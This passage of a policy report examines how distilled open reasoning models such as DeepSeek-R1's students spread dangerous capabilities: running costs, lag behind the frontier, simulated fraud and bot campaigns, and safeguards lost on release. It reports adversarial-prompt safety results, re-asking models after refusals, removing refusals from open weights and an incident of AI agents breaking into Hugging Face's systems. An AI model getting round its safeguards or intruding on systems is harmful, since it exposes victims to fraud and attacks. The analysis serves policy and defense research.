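| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory. The 32-billion-parameter student is far too big for it at 16 bits but fits easily at 4 bits. At 8 bits, R1 is slightly too big even for a standard server with eight 80 GB H100 chips. R1's mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because each token may use different parameters.

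Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If the scale is 0.016, the available values are the multiples of 0.016 from −0.128 to 0.112, and a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.032. Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 whether these rounding errors make R1's students worse. They found almost no loss at 4 bits on tests of mathematics, science and programming, but a serious risk of loss below that. A home user can therefore expect roughly the published scores from a 4-bit copy, but cannot rely on using even fewer bits to fit a larger model on the same card.

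Epoch AI assumes that a typical 4-bit model needs 0.54 bytes of GPU memory per parameter for its weights, plus about 7 GB for a cache of intermediate results for the text so far and 2 GB for other software. On these assumptions, the RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and its predecessor, the 24 GB RTX 4090, can hold one of about 27 billion.

The cache matters most for reasoning models because it grows with every token they write. Epoch AI estimates that it takes 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and about 16 GB for 20,000, which some reasoning models now average. At that length, a 32-billion-parameter model would run out of memory on the card before it finished. That estimate looks too high for recent designs, which store fewer values per token. Qwen2.5-32B, the base of DeepSeek's student, stores 131,072 values per token, so at 8 bits a cache for 20,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB and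 the whole model needs about 22 GB.

In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 GB of shared memory, enough to hold R1 at 4 bits. Users can also keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the card can read its memory, because the card must read every active weight once for each token it writes. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB per second, so with 17.6 GB of weights it can write at most about 100 tokens per second for a single user. At that speed, an answer of 5,400 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's training set, takes just under a minute. At the card's full 575 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about a tenth of a cent per answer, or about 24 cents per million tokens. The main expense is the card, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025.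 An 8-billion-parameter student can run on a much cheaper one.

### The cost of failed attempts

A low price per token doesn't save money if a model needs far more tokens to solve a problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used four kinds of puzzle whose length they could vary, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets in a string close properly. Each model attempted 100 puzzles of each kind at each of twelve lengths, from 2 items to 500.

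When the small models got a puzzle right, they did not use systematically more tokens than the large ones. They succeeded less often, however, and their success fell off quickly as the puzzles grew. Laber and colleagues describe the chance of solving a puzzle with n items as

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is the chance of success on a trivially short puzzle, p_∞ is the chance on a very long one, where the model may be guessing, and ν measures how quickly success falls as puzzles get longer. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6.

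We can use these figures to roughly estimate the cost per solved problem. We assume that p_0 is 1 and p_∞ is 0, that failed attempts are as long as successful ones, and that cost per token is proportional to model size, so the largest student's tokens cost 47 times as much as the smallest student's.

| Numbers to add | Success, 1.5 billion | Success, 70 billion | Small model's cost per solution, relative to the large one's |
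|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 24 |

The small model is much cheaper on short problems but does very poorly on long ones, and the two models cost the same at around 110 numbers. This estimate probably understates the small model's cost, because failed attempts can be very long. Laber and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 75,000 tokens, and on the bracket puzzles the smaller models often gave no answer.

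Larger students that still fit on one card do much better. The fitted trend gives a 32-billion-parameter student a ν of about 210, so it should solve nearly 40 percent of the 200-number problems, at a lower cost per solution than the 70-billion-parameter student. All of these models date from January 2025. Their base models differ, so size may not explain every difference between them.

Retrying helps only a user who can recognize success. A hacker can test whether an exploit works by running it, and can leave a home computer making attempts overnight. A novice who asks a small model how to grow a virus has no quick way to tell the right answer from the many wrong ones. The low cost of running small models is therefore more useful for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

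### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri has made the most thorough attempt to measure both how fast capable models are shrinking and how much computing power their misuse would take. To measure the shrinkage, he averaged six benchmark scores for each of more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. He then tracked the 25th-percentile size of the models scoring above a given average at each date. For models averaging above 35 percent, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 percent.

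This measure depends partly on what people choose to upload. If hobbyists add hundreds of variants of one good 7-billion-parameter model, the figure falls even though small models haven't improved. The leaderboard also closed in February 2025, so the tenfold drop predates most of the small reasoning models. Progress since then seems to have been at least as fast, judging by Qwen3.5-9B's lead over R1 on science questions.

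For the second question, Puri modeled four campaigns on real cases.

| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | A 2015 attack on the company Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails over 15 to 30 days |
| Political bots | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Scam calls in the voice of a relative | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |
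| Fake nude images | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images over 50 to 100 days |

He ran small text, image and audio models on a V100, a data-center chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, and measured the operations and memory traffic each step required. He then simulated each campaign many times with different message lengths, model sizes and schedules. To allow for tasks he had left out, such as researching the victims or writing long chains of reasoning, he raised his upper estimates tenfold. Ten V100s, which he says would cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, were enough to run every campaign even at the upper estimate.

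A hundred thousand posts of 100 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. One RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per second could write them in about 28 hours, using less than $3 of electricity.

But computing power was never the main obstacle to these crimes. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit bots both came years before language models could write convincing messages. Puri's simulated fraudster already controls company email accounts, and a bot network on the Brexit scale needs thousands of accounts that X, formerly Twitter, has not yet banned. DeepNude, which was downloaded more than 95,000 times in its first week, shows that people do misuse small models, but it was a 2019 image generator and did not come from distilling large language models. The simulation shows that running costs will not stop such campaigns, but it shows little about how much small language models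 add to what criminals could already do.

It also assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, as Puri acknowledges. Hackenburg's experiments support the assumption for short political messages. There is less evidence that it holds for an email exchange in which the victim asks awkward questions.

Puri presents his results as a challenge to compute thresholds, but he measured the compute needed to run a model, whereas thresholds count the compute needed to train it. A 30-billion-parameter model uses about 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write the 10 million tokens, one seventeen-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A lower threshold would restrict this campaign only if it covered the training of the model used. The simulation is more relevant to American export controls, which limit chip sales regardless of how the buyer uses the chips. Those controls don't cover the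 V100 or the M2 Ultra, an Apple desktop chip that could handle most of the simulated workloads.

He also goes too far in claiming that every ordinary workload takes more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. He puts a day of call-center transcription at no more than 10^14 FLOP and a day of screening a company's email at no more than 10^15, but the bot network's posts take at least 10^16 at two operations per parameter per token. The claim is safer for his heavier examples, such as protein-structure prediction (10^17 to 10^18 by his estimate) and training a recommendation engine.

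### How far models on one card trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size, fitting a trend line to each group. The small models trailed by an average of 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's composite index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Some of the small models' progress came from better hardware, because Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 came out.

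Epoch AI does not appear to have repeated the comparison, but its later data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3. On this measure the small model was 10 to 12 months behind. One model cannot establish a trend, and the margin of error on its score, from 141 to 151, could change the lag by several months. Qwen 3.5 Flash also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do worse than models of the same total size that use all their parameters, so another model of this size may have been closer to the frontier.

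Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put the average ECI lag of the best open models of any size at 3 months in October 2025, and at 4 months for the period since January 2026.

In 2026 the best open models were about 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones, a problem Epoch AI has warned about for small models. Part of the difference may also come from how the models are tested, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve the models imperfectly. If the lag also doubles for models that run on a single graphics card, their real lag is well over a year.

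| Models compared with the frontier | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, to August 2025 | Four general measures | 6 to 12 months |
| One gaming card, February 2026 (one model) | ECI | 10 to 12 months |
| Open models of any size, since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Open models of any size, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | Government cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
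| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

General benchmarks may be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, so the cyber results matter more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

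AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even at release. The network had no active defenders. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

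The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but rates it significantly below the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months on a cyber version of the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are far too large for a gaming card, and nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for models that do fit on one. On the general ECI, the small Qwen model trailed the best large open models by a further 6 to 8 months. If the gap is the same for hacking, models that run on one gaming card would be 10 to 15 months behind the frontier, and one might match Mythos Preview in 2027. This estimate is little more than a guess. Small models may fall further behind on long attacks than on benchmarks, and AISI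 warns that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### The time this gives defenders

Falling costs explain why capabilities spread, but they don't by themselves let weaker actors catch up. According to Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months, and the amount of compute a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, these trends halved the cost about every six and a half months. Over four years that is a 160-fold drop, close to the drop in the classifier's training cost.

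In the model that Heim and Pilz developed with Brown, the largest developers reach a dangerous capability first and smaller ones follow. Heim and Pilz call the time in between the critical period. Governments can use it to learn about the capability from the leading developer and build defenses.

The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant and that all actors get the same improvements at the same time. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the critical period. Open release shortens it, and distillation has much the same effect for small models. DeepSeek released its distilled models on the same day as R1, and they had most of its mathematical ability, so that ability was available on home computers as soon as the large model was released. A specialized biology model may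 not follow this sequence, since Heim and Pilz note that some dangerous models might never need much compute.

In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a strategy based on this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She argues that attempts to stop a capability from spreading permanently would fail or require very intrusive controls, so governments should treat the spread as likely and use the buffer to make society more resilient. AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as "preparation time". Compute thresholds therefore remain useful despite distillation, because tests of a model above the threshold can warn governments about what a model on a home computer may be able to do a year or so later, even if the law never covers the smaller model.

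The warning is more useful when people can act on it quickly. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but users remain exposed until they receive the fix. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. For that kind of attack, the relevant buffer is the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and a lag between models can't lengthen that time.

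Other defenders are much slower. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defense, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can. Ten months may be enough for a large bank to search its software with a frontier model, but many hospitals will still be running their old equipment.

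In biology, a better model may not help the defender much, because people still have to make and distribute a vaccine. Puri recommends controlling physical inputs instead. Someone with a virus's genetic sequence still needs a laboratory and materials, and officials can restrict access to those whatever model the person used. For fraud and disinformation, he suggests public education and faster incident reporting. He admits that these measures need money and coordination between many sectors to work at scale. A buffer of 6 to 12 months is short for that, so governments would have to start before a frontier model shows the capability.

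### Cheap hosted models

The low cost of running a small model may not matter much if anyone can rent a larger one very cheaply. AISI reports that an attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of an RTX 5090, an attacker could pay for about 2,100 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is probably much better at hacking than any model the card could hold.

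This argument is convincing as far as money goes. Almost any attacker who can afford a $2,500 card could also afford a hosted model, so distillation doesn't make misuse much cheaper.

A hosted model lacks privacy. In 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of hackers linked to foreign governments, and Puri expects such bans to make offline models more attractive to criminals. A host may also keep payment records and logs that investigators can request after an attack, while a model on a home computer leaves no such records.

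Hosted open models are less protected against misuse than this implies, because any company can offer them and some will monitor their customers less carefully than OpenAI does. AISI ran its open models through outside hosts, and safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. A customer can also rent a bare server for a few tens of dollars an hour and load the weights onto it. The server company then knows who is paying but usually not what the model is doing.

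An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model on someone else's computer, where the misuse may be noticed, and a weaker one run privately. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended company will probably need the stronger model and may accept some risk of discovery. A fraudster who needs only fluent emails loses little by using the weaker one. As small models improve, they will become good enough for more kinds of misuse, even if the gap between them and the frontier never shrinks.

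## Open release and the loss of safeguards

The fifth step of the proliferation argument is that developers readily release student models as open weights. DeepSeek published all six of R1's students on the day it published R1. But developers have also released some of the largest models, so small size and low training compute are probably not the main reasons for release. An open model keeps its full capability but loses every safeguard that ran on the developer's servers. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and for R1 these are much weaker.

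### Why developers release weights

The EU's AI Act gives open developers a small legal advantage. Under Article 53, providers that publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source license don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Open providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All open providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so providers of open models below that threshold have the lightest duties of any general-purpose model providers.

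A developer who wants to publish weights therefore has one more reason to stay below 10^25. It is a weak reason, because documentation costs little compared with training, and the much heavier duties above the threshold apply to both open and closed models. It also can't explain the release of the models distilled from R1, which came more than six months before the duties began.

The exemption depends on the license. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output. Four of the six students started from Qwen models, which Alibaba published under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. The other two started from Llama models. Meta's license for those prohibits a list of harmful uses, although a criminal can ignore the prohibition. It also requires companies with more than 700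 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an open-source license can't include user limits of this kind, so the two Llama students probably don't qualify for the exemption.

Commercial motives are stronger, but they don't consistently favor small models. OpenAI and Google attract developers with modest open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, while keeping their best models closed so they don't give away their main product. For such companies, small size and openness go together. But customers who can run a small model themselves don't pay its developer for hosting. Few customers can run a very large model, so a company that publishes one can still charge most users for access.

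A company's business strategy seems to be a better predictor of whether its models are open than their size, whether they were distilled, or whether they exceed the EU's compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is open although it exceeds that threshold. Gemini Nano is small, distilled and below the threshold, but it is closed. Chinese companies have released models of every size. According to The Wire China, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping called the next day for China to "encourage open-source". K3 is 70 times the size of the largest model that fits on one gaming card, and at 4 bits per parameter its weights alone would take up 1,400 GB.

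A model's size matters more after its weights are released, because it determines who can run the model privately. Running K3 takes a rack of expensive chips, but millions of people already own a computer that can run one of the smaller models distilled from R1.

### Why a release is permanent

Copies of a model's weights work without any connection to the developer, so they keep working if the developer deletes the original, and nobody has to switch to a safer version. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of models that included one with 7 billion parameters, and withdrew it almost immediately because they had skipped the company's toxicity testing. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back online.

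Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's open letter supporting open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter by August.

Testing before release is more important for open models, and also harder, because developers cannot recall the weights. A closed model's developer can respond when users discover a new way to misuse it, but an open model's developer has to anticipate what people will be able to do with the weights years later. By then, better tools and more training data may allow harmful uses that were not possible when the developer tested the model.

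### Safeguards in the weights and on the host's servers

DeepSeek protects R1 with safety training and a filter. For the training, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe to build a second model that scored R1's answers for safety, and it rewarded R1 for high scores. This training shaped R1's weights, so every downloaded copy has its effects. The filter, which runs on DeepSeek's own service, checks each question against a list of keywords and sends any conversation with a match to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a set of safety rules. If V3 flags R1's answer for breaking the rules, the system can retract it. Someone who runs R1 privately doesn't have this filter.

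*DeepSeek-R1* reports the filter's effect. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects including discrimination, crime, self-harm and professional ethics. It then combined them with adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o judged the answers. The figures for closed models include the effect of any filters their owners run.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Unsafe, adversarial prompts (%) | Refusals, adversarial prompts (%) |
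|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about six in seven adversarial prompts. The filter stopped about 95 percent of those answers, but it is blunt, since R1 refused 87 percent of the prompts with it on. The test contained only risky questions, so it doesn't show how often the filter blocks harmless ones. V3 has the same base model as R1 but resisted adversarial prompts much better without the filter, so the training that taught R1 to reason may have weakened its resistance.

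These percentages are of little use for judging dangerous capability. Many of the questions concern prejudice or family and workplace ethics, and an answer can be unsafe by DeepSeek's standards without helping anyone to cause serious harm. Even so, the gap between the two R1 rows is a fair measure of how much of the service's safety is lost when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 add a similar filter, but someone who downloads the model for a harmful purpose has no reason to add one.

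A host can also look for suspicious patterns in its customers' behavior. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. Nobody could have done this if those people had been running an open model on their own computers.

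### Safety tests of R1's students

DeepSeek's figures describe R1, and the smaller models distilled from it didn't go through the same safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for the distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They learned only from R1's answers, most of which solved mathematics and programming problems. Small reasoning models can be given safety training, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about written safety policies before it answers.

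Researchers at the telecom company China Unicom tested all six students in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares each one with the official chat version of the model it came from. The models had to recognize risky content in multiple-choice questions and respond to risky requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the second task.

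| Student | Risk recognition, chat version (%) | Risk recognition, student (%) | Harmful answers, chat version (%) | Harmful answers, student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
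| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally made the models less safe, but their results are more mixed. Four of the six students were worse than the chat version at recognizing risky content, and all six were worse at recognizing discrimination, but four of the six gave fewer harmful answers. The requests used to test for harmful answers covered only discrimination and "violation of values", so that test provides almost no evidence about weapons or hacking.

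The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. Zhang and colleagues treat the chat versions as the students' starting points, but DeepSeek started five of the six from base models that never had the chat versions' safety training, so distillation could not have removed it. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing between a student and the chat version.

Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer decline in safety on the English tests for this pair. From Llama to the student, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9 to 46.0 percent on a broad set of requests that break company policies or government rules, from 27.1 to 22.3 percent on requests for help with cyberattacks, from 70.4 to 43.2 percent on requests to misuse a tool that runs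 code, and from 4 percent to zero on a test of spear phishing, or fraud aimed at a particular person. OpenAI's closed o3-mini scored between 70 and 95 percent on the four tests.

The two studies partly disagree about this pair, since Zhang and colleagues found that the student gave half as many harmful answers as Llama 3.3. The tests differed in language and subject, which may explain the disagreement. Llama 3.3 is weaker in Chinese, and DeepSeek's training set included Chinese text. Zhou's results are more relevant to proliferation because three of the four tests concern hacking or fraud. However, a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one gaming card, and nobody seems to have run the same before-and-after test on a small student that started from a chat model.

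Zhou and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' answers scored higher for helpfulness when both kinds of model answered a harmful request. A reasoning model that refuses as often as its predecessor may therefore still be more dangerous.

The number of refusals a student model inherits matters little for deliberate misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. Refusals matter more for businesses and ordinary users, who may assume a student is as safe as the model it came from. They are also easy to add. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole R1 series on about 50,000 examples, which raised the refusal rate by about 18 percentage points without noticeably harming the models' reasoning.

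### Leaving hazardous text out of training

A more durable safeguard is for the model never to learn the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to remove text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, using a filter with two stages:

1. Software searches every document for terms from a blocklist. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training set.
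2. A small classifier model reads the rest and discards those it judges hazardous.

The filter used less than 1 percent as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught. The resulting models did no better than chance on a hard version of the WMDP biology questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

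The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also broke one of those earlier safeguards but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

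But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard prevented this, but combining further training with supplied passages defeated every defense they tried. They note that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. However, that person may still need the model to explain it.

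The experiment also used fairly weak models. By the rule of thumb, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-32B. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering is probably also less suitable for preventing hacking, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as fixing it, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

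Distillation also complicates data filtering. Only the developer who pre-trains a model can filter its pre-training data, so DeepSeek could not have filtered the data for its Qwen and Llama students. If Alibaba had filtered Qwen's data, a teacher with the missing knowledge might have restored some of it. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set had 14 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Little of it concerned biology, but a distiller who wanted a biology model could include more.

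### Unlearning before distillation

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Most methods hide the knowledge without erasing it, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that distilling the unlearned model into a newly initialized student can make the removal more lasting.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, using Korean to stand in for dangerous knowledge. They then distilled a teacher trained only on English into two students, a copy of the bilingual model and a model with random weights. Both students learned to imitate the teacher almost perfectly, including its poor Korean. When the researchers trained both on Korean, the copy relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it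 about as slowly as the teacher. The copy's weights evidently still held knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

In practice, a developer won't have a teacher that never saw the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The student was again much slower to relearn Korean. They also ran an experiment on arithmetic, trying to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One unlearning method gave worse results there because it had damaged the wanted skills and left some of the unwanted ones.

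Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them through distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to replace. If α is 0, the model is unchanged, and if α and β are both 1, it is entirely random. More damage makes relearning harder but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. The method brought improvements on WMDP questions as well, but most of the evidence comes from very small models and stand-in skills such as Korean.

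R1's students don't benefit from this effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing models and kept their weights, as Lee and colleagues did with the copy that relearned Korean quickly, so any hazardous knowledge in Qwen2.5-32B is probably still in the R1 student built from it. The method would suit a company that distills small models during pre-training, as Google did with some Gemma models.

This protection would also remove much of the compute savings from distillation. If the 60 percent figure held for a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, the procedure would take about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1,300 times as much as DeepSeek's fine-tuning. That would trigger the Commission's one-third rule, so the company would take on a provider's duties. A company that uses little compute to distill a student without this protection avoids those duties.

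### The marginal risk of one small model

Even if an open model has no working safeguards, its release may add little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess this marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. Applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the email fraud that Puri simulated, they might look like this:

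1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal runs the model at home to write emails that trick a company's staff into sending money.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** The Ubiquiti fraud succeeded before language models could help. Criminals had also been able to download Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B since September 2024.
3. **Assess the existing defenses.** Companies use spam filters and require a second person to approve large payments. Banks check unusual transfers.
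4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Nobody appears to have tested this student on fraud. In Zhou's phishing test, the 70-billion-parameter student scored 1.96 out of 5 for manipulative skill, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3, which had itself attempted the fraud in 96 percent of conversations.
5. **Consider how hard the new risk is to defend against.** Payment checks work regardless of who wrote the email, but employees who rely on spotting clumsy language would be easier to fool.
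6. **State the uncertainties.** This assessment uses a larger student as a substitute. The victim in Zhou's test was another language model, and Llama 3.3 did the grading. A criminal could also fine-tune the student for fraud.

The marginal risk looks small, mainly because a criminal could already use a model of the same size. Distillation mostly improved the student's mathematics, programming and science, which aren't needed to write a fraudulent email.

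In biology, the same procedure could not get past the fourth step, because no one has measured whether the student, with its better science scores, is also more useful to a person in a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models, and it is still too thin for small models in biology.

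The result also depends on the date. Since January 2025, the models distilled from R1 have counted as part of the existing risk in the second step, which lowers the marginal risk of every later model like them. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem with judging each release only against the last one.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 17 July Dean Ball, a co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating developers who now worked at OpenAI, called open models ungovernable once released. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight*, he opposed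 an explicit ban but suggested that agencies could issue guidance vague enough to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models.

Twenty-five companies and organizations, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, published their open letter a week later. Within days it had more than 70 signatories, including Google, Meta and OpenAI itself. The signatories argue that open models let universities and small firms use advanced AI cheaply, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and allow many outsiders to find and fix faults. They say attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also regard closed models as risky because a few companies become single points of failure. They want the law to target the unlawful use of distillation to copy closed models, not the technique itself.

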